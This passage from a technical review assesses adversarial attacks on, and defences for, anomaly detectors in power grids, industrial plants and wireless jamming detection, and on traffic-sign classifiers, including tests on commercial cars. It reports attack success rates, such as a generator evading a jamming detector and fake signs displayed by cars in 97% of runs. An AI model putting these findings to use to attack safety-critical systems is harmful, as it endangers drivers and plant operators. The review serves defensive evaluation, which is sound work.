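Even on unaltered records, 95% accuracy is only seven percentage points better than a detector would score by labelling everything normal, because only 53,900 of the 449,919 test records were hostile. If all the errors at 95% accuracy were missed attacks, the detector would miss about 42% of the hostile records. If they were all false alarms, it would raise about 4,300 a day at SWaT's rate of one record a second. The altered records may also have been impossible in a real plant, because JSMA treats every reading as a number it can adjust gradually,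 including readings from pumps that can only be on or off.

Two other studies attack undefended grid detectors and show what a transfer test should include. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) used an ensemble of surrogate models to attack detectors on two standard simulated grids with 30 and 118 connection points. The attack could change up to nine features and changed about seven on average on the smaller grid. It concealed attacked lines while causing false alarms on others, so counting only one kind of error would understate the damage.

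The result of a transfer test can depend on the choice of surrogate. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) compared how well attacks transferred between quantum and classical detectors. The direction of the difference depended on how well the surrogate fitted the data, so the paper does not claim that either kind transfers better. Some of its detectors flagged 54% to 65% of natural grid events before any attack. Like LightGBM in Alatawi's tests, they may look robust partly because they flag so many events.

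### CITADEL and radio jamming

An attacker can stop a factory's wireless sensors from reporting by jamming their radio link. In *CITADEL*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) built a detector that looks for jamming in channel state information, which measures how the radio path changes the signal's strength and phase in each of 52 narrow frequency bands. The attacker tries to disguise the jamming so that the detector labels the signal normal.

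CITADEL is designed to detect jamming in two stages. A very small network on each sensor examines eight-second windows of data and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful computer. That computer uses a classifier to detect known types of jamming and three anomaly scores to detect unfamiliar ones. The scores measure how confident the classifier is, how far the input lies from known classes, and how much the classifier's answer changes when a generative model's reconstruction replaces the input.

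Each component of CITADEL is trained on ordinary recordings, without adversarial examples. Bouferroum and colleagues rely on the combination of stages and scores for robustness. CITADEL therefore provides evidence about an alternative or possible addition to adversarial training, but not about mixed training.

When signals were not disguised, CITADEL detected all the known attacks and 97.1% of unfamiliar ones, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The transfer tests used 50-step PGD examples computed on four kinds of surrogate model. The attacks' success rate was 0.0% in four of the seven jamming categories and reached 1.95% in the worst, "burst triangle", where CITADEL misses about 5% of windows even without an adversarial attack.

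The table compares four attacks on "sweeping" jamming, which moves across the frequency range. All used the largest perturbation budget, ε = 0.10.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Sweeping windows that evade detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the second stage | White-box | 0.57 |
| PGD examples from surrogates | No access | Under 1 |
| Square, 2,000 queries | Outputs | 4.1 |
| Magmaw, a generator trained on surrogates | No access | 57.9 |

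Square also reached 11.0% on burst triangle. When a query attack beats a white-box one, the gradient attack may be weak. Bouferroum and colleagues instead argue that the two stages have almost perpendicular gradients, so no single direction fools both, whereas Square can search freely because it doesn't need gradients.

That explanation doesn't account for the last row. A window that the first stage labels normal never reaches the second, so the attacker has to fool only the first. White-box PGD aimed at the first stage succeeded less than 0.7% of the time on average over three types of jamming, so its success rate on sweeping was at most about 2%. Magmaw evaded CITADEL 57.9% of the time on sweeping without access to the model's weights, mainly by fooling that same stage. The gradient attacks clearly missed many perturbations that work, so their low success rates don't reliably measure white-box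 robustness.

Magmaw learned its perturbations on surrogates, so it is also a transfer attack, and a far more effective one than the PGD examples. The near-zero transfer rates therefore show only that CITADEL resists transferred PGD examples, not that it resists transfer attacks in general.

Bouferroum and colleagues argue that fooling the first stage is not a security breach, because jamming strong enough to disrupt the link would alter the measurements and the second stage would then detect it. Fewer than 5% of Magmaw's examples fooled the second stage on known types of jamming. But the second stage can't detect jamming in windows that the first stage dismisses. One remedy would be to send it a random sample of those windows. Another would be to train the first stage on examples from Magmaw as well as white-box ones. However, the first stage has only 1,362 parameters, and Mądry and colleagues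 found that very small networks failed to learn from PGD examples at all. The defender does get many chances to detect sustained jamming, because the attacker has to evade detection in every window, unlike an intruder who needs only one of many tries to succeed.

An attacker who controls the link between the two stages can do better by replaying old measurements, which fooled the second stage 93.7% of the time. Replayed data are physically consistent because they are real measurements from an earlier time. The proposed defences are authentication and a one-time code on each window, which stop replays without changing the classifier.

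### Scarce faults, changing plants and simulated tests

Adversarial training needs many varied examples, but few attacks or serious faults have been recorded in grids and plants. SWaT contains tens of thousands of attack records, but they come from only 36 attacks, and consecutive seconds of one attack are nearly identical. Computing several adversarial versions of each record adds variations of those attacks but no new kinds. Simulation can supply more examples, as in the power-quality study, but the classifier then learns faults as the simulator models them.

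A classifier may not work equally well even at two points on the same grid. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) notes that relays in different places record measurements with different statistical properties. CITADEL's thresholds are also site-specific, so a new factory would have to recalibrate them. Plants also change after training, as operators replace pumps or alter settings. The operator of a safety-critical plant may have to requalify each retrained detector, in addition to testing it against newly generated attacks.

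Mustafa and colleagues describe industrial devices as short of computing power and often too outdated for modern protections. Most of the extra computation in adversarial training happens before deployment, which helps, but robust networks usually have to be larger than ordinary ones. If a detector stays in service for many years, attackers will have surrogate models and methods that did not exist when it was trained, so a fixed set of adversarial examples will become outdated before the equipment does.

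To measure how misleading simulator results can be, Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance to recordings from the simulated chemical process and from a real liquid-sodium facility, then tested 11 detectors on both. Some disturbances changed related sensor readings together to keep the physics plausible. The main results are for an attacker who knows the process and keeps each channel within its limits, so a simple limit alarm would not go off. Blakely fixed the false alarm rate at 0.1%, which would still mean about 86 false alarms a day for a detector that makes one decision a second.

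On the simulator, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances, while the neural detectors caught at least 89% of instances for only two. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real plant, where the neural detectors had the lowest rates. The detectors ranked similarly on both, so a simulator may help an operator choose a detector but can't predict how often it will work. An operator should also compare any adversarially trained network with a classical detector such as PCA, which may already perform better.

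Blakely did not optimise the disturbances against the detectors, so an adaptive attacker would probably do more damage. CITADEL's tests have the opposite limitation, because the team optimised the attacks but added them to recordings in software and never transmitted them. Operators can't safely try such attacks on a live grid or a running plant, so purpose-built testbeds like SWaT are the closest substitute.

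## Traffic-sign recognition

Researchers can test an attack on a real car by driving it past an altered road sign and watching the dashboard, so they can compare attacks on a classifier with attacks on the finished product that contains it. Traffic signs also show what happens when a defender trains against one kind of change and the attacker makes another.

### Faint changes to every pixel and stickers on a sign

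Most adversarial training prepares a classifier for small changes to every pixel, and undefended sign classifiers are very vulnerable to these. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), ten steps of white-box PGD at ε = 0.05 cut one network's accuracy from 84.9% to 12.4% on LISA, a set of American road-sign images. But this attack edits the image after the camera has taken it, which someone at the roadside can't do. They also can't change parts of the background such as the sky.

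An adversarial sticker on a sign makes large changes to a few pixels. It has to keep fooling the classifier as the car approaches, while the sign grows in the image and the angle and light change. Printing, blur and resizing tend to erase faint patterns, so physical attacks usually need strong ones.

A classifier that resists every change within the limit used in training may still fail against a sticker. On a 32 × 32 image, an attack at ε = 8/255 can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, for a total of 8,192. A 7 × 7 sticker covers only 49 pixels but can change each by up to 255 levels, for a total of 12,495. If the classifier were a weighted sum with weights of equal size, the sticker could move its score about one and a half times as far as the faint attack. If the weights varied, the attacker could move the score further by placing the sticker where they were largest. A sticker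 can also hide the digits of a speed limit, which a faint change leaves visible.

### Training on rectangular occlusions

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, kept the min-max objective of PGD training but replaced the attack inside it. For each training image, their method does the following:

1. Slide a grey rectangle over the image and find the position that raises the loss most.
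2. Keep the rectangle there and run PGD only on the pixels inside it, with a budget large enough for almost any colour.
3. Train the network to give the resulting image its original label.

Testing every position is slow, so a faster version uses the gradient to select a few promising positions and tests only those. Both versions recompute the attack as the network changes, so training with either one is a form of white-box adversarial training.

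Occlusion training was tested on 16 types of sign from LISA, using a small network and a 7 × 7 square that covered about 5% of the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three versions of the network. The sticker attack placed several small rectangles in a fixed arrangement on 40 stop signs. The patch attack used one square and aimed for a particular wrong label. PGD training raised its perturbation budget in stages to 16/255, and occlusion training used the faster search with 50 PGD steps.

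| Training | Unaltered signs | Stickers on stop signs | Patch over 10% of image | Every pixel, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.7 | 25.0 | 58.6 | 24.7 |
| PGD | 97.0 | 42.5 | 70.2 | 86.8 |
| Occlusion | 95.6 | 81.5 | 89.3 | 46.9 |

Each defence works best against the kind of attack it was trained on. The PGD-trained network correctly labels nearly 87% of signs with faint changes but only 17 of the 40 stop signs with stickers. Occlusion training gives some protection against faint changes at 8/255 but almost none at 16/255, where accuracy is 6.7% for the occlusion-trained network, 5.1% for the undefended network and 54.0% for the PGD-trained network.

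The best occlusion-trained network, which used the full search and 30 PGD steps, reached 90.5% accuracy on stop signs with stickers. Its accuracy on unaltered signs was 92.5%, about six points below the undefended network's. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, was 62.5% accurate on the signs with stickers.

The results on photographs of ten people's faces were even more lopsided. Here the training rectangle covered about 10% of the image, and the columns show percentage accuracy under patches of increasing size.

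| Training | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Occlusion | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |

PGD training was worse than no defence against small patches. Occlusion training worked well even against patches 50% larger than its training rectangle, but failed against patches that covered a quarter of the image. The size of the rectangle therefore acts as a perturbation budget, which a defender can set too low, as with ε.

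Wu and colleagues added all their stickers to digital images. They regard their results as a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, because real stickers must also work from many viewpoints. That bound is reasonable for the kinds of attacks they tested, but it doesn't cover other physical attacks. They also used LISA-CNN, which may have made the undefended results look worse than a modern classifier's would. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that LISA-CNN was significantly easier to fool than general-purpose networks.

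### Proving that a patch cannot work

Masking can also give a guarantee against adversarial patches. PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence, masks parts of the image before classifying it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, against one square patch covering up to 2.4% of the image.

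The defence has 36 square masks, placed so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. It first classifies the image under each mask. If the answers differ, it checks each minority answer by adding a second mask. A wrong answer caused by the patch should change when the second mask covers the patch. If the first mask already covers the patch, the answer should stay the same whichever second mask is added. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks, no such patch can change the final answer.

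With an ordinary ResNet-50, this guarantee held for only 4.8% of test images. A mask over the centre of a sign often hides the symbol that identifies it, and many speed-limit signs look the same without their digits. Saxena and colleagues retrained the network on images with two of the masks applied, choosing central masks more often, and the guarantee then held for 60.0% of test images. Clean accuracy with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

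Measured accuracy under computed patches was 85.7%, compared with 74.6% for the defence with the ordinary network. On the 2,000 images tested, true robust accuracy for this threat model must therefore lie between the guaranteed 60.0% and the measured 85.7%. The upper figure is probably an overestimate because the attack targeted the network without its masks and placed each patch at random.

The guarantee covers a single square patch, so it would not apply to the separate stickers in Wu and colleagues' stop-sign test. Classifying one image also takes up to 666 passes through the network, which is a heavy load for a computer in a moving car.

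### Several attacks on one sign classifier

An attacker can also project light onto a sign or cast a shadow over it. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested common defences against stickers, light and shadow. On GTSRB, JPEG compression raised one network's accuracy under stickers by 8.7 points, and storing colours less precisely raised another's by 9.0 points. But input-cleaning defences like these consistently reduced accuracy under shadows, and randomly resizing and padding the image lowered accuracy on unattacked images by up to 22.6 points. The paper's own method, which uses a vision-language model to help train a smaller sign classifier, improved the accuracy of every tested network under all three attacks. Its largest gain on LISA was 13.2 points against light, from 42.3%.

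*RPF-MAD* (2025) comes closer to mixed training. It first trains a network against many different attacks on CIFAR-10, which contains no road signs, then fine-tunes it on GTSRB with a single PGD-style attack.

Four of its tests use transfer attacks, which are built on the pre-trained network and then directed at the fine-tuned sign classifier. Average accuracy was 89.0%, and the published attack success rates imply a clean accuracy of about 90%, so these attacks had almost no effect. The transfer tests alone would not have distinguished this defence from Gen-AF, an earlier one that scored 89.2% on them but was less robust to attacks built on the fine-tuned classifier itself.

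The paper gives two different accuracies under AutoAttack, 78.2% and 50.2%, without reconciling them. The lower figure is more plausible, because several similar networks in the paper had only about 65% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack is normally stronger. If the lower figure is correct, a white-box attacker could make the classifier misread about half of the signs, while attacks transferred from the pre-trained network would hardly affect it.

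None of these tests of *RPF-MAD* included a physical attack. *PBCAT* (2025) combines small patches with faint changes to the entire image during training, and reports significantly better robustness in several settings. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that sign classifiers need this combination, but measuring how much it helps would require testing the same classifier against stickers, faint changes and transferred versions of both.

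### Published attacks on commercial cars

An attacker who places an altered sign beside a road usually has no access to the model weights in passing cars, so the attack has to transfer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. The result showed that such an attack was possible, but not how often published attacks would work on other cars.

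*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested four commercial cars against existing academic hiding attacks, which try to stop a car from recognising a real sign. Only 2 of 30 tests succeeded (6.67%), far below the 51.6% laboratory success rate in the original papers.

The average also hides a serious weakness, because some attacks always worked against a particular function of one system but didn't transfer to the others. A sticker's failure on three other models does little to protect the owner of a vulnerable car, since an attacker who can buy or rent that model can find out in advance which attack works.

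Each test had only three runs, too few to rule out an attack that works intermittently. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs with probability 1/8. The tests also used attacks designed for academic models, so the results don't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting a sign to a specific commercial system.

### How a car's memory changes the result

The study identifies memory as a likely reason for the low success rate. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, even if later camera images don't show it clearly. An attacker trying to hide a sign must therefore prevent recognition for the vehicle's entire approach, while a single recognition may be enough to make a false sign appear.

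The study proposes measures of success that take this into account. In a simplified version, let rᵢ be the chance that the car recognises a real sign in image i despite the attack, and fᵢ the chance that it accepts a false one. If a single recognition is enough and the images are independent, then over the whole approach:

chance of hiding the real sign = ∏ᵢ (1 − rᵢ)

chance of showing the false sign = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)

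Suppose a hiding attack makes the classifier misread a sign in 90% of images. Over 20 images, the chance that the car never recognises the sign is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Over the same number of images, a false sign that the classifier accepts 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of appearing on the dashboard.

Consecutive images, however, are not independent. If all 20 images gave the same result, the attacks would succeed 90% and 10% of the time, the same as on single images. A real car would fall somewhere between full independence and identical results, but memory would still make hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier.

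A later test of false signs supports the same conclusion. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested two commercial cars by driving them past fake signs created with a text-to-image model, ten times for each arrangement. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory so that one run would not affect the next. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of runs.

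The second study used a newer attack and different cars, and took place on a sunny afternoon, so the difference between 6.67% and 97% does not measure the effect of memory alone. The difference does show that the low rate for hiding attacks is no reason to consider commercial systems safe from altered signs in general. Neither rate measures how often a car would brake or speed up in response. In the second study, a person in the back seat recorded only what the displays showed, and one of the cars could not recognise stop signs at all.

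A manufacturer can change these results without retraining the classifier. In the example above, requiring three recognitions in a row would reduce the chance of the false sign appearing from 88% to about 1.6%. But it would also raise the attacker's chance of hiding the real sign from 12% to about 98%, because the attacker would only have to interrupt each run of recognitions. To find out which rule is safer, the manufacturer has to test complete approaches by a vehicle to a sign, because robust accuracy on single images doesn't measure the rule's effect.
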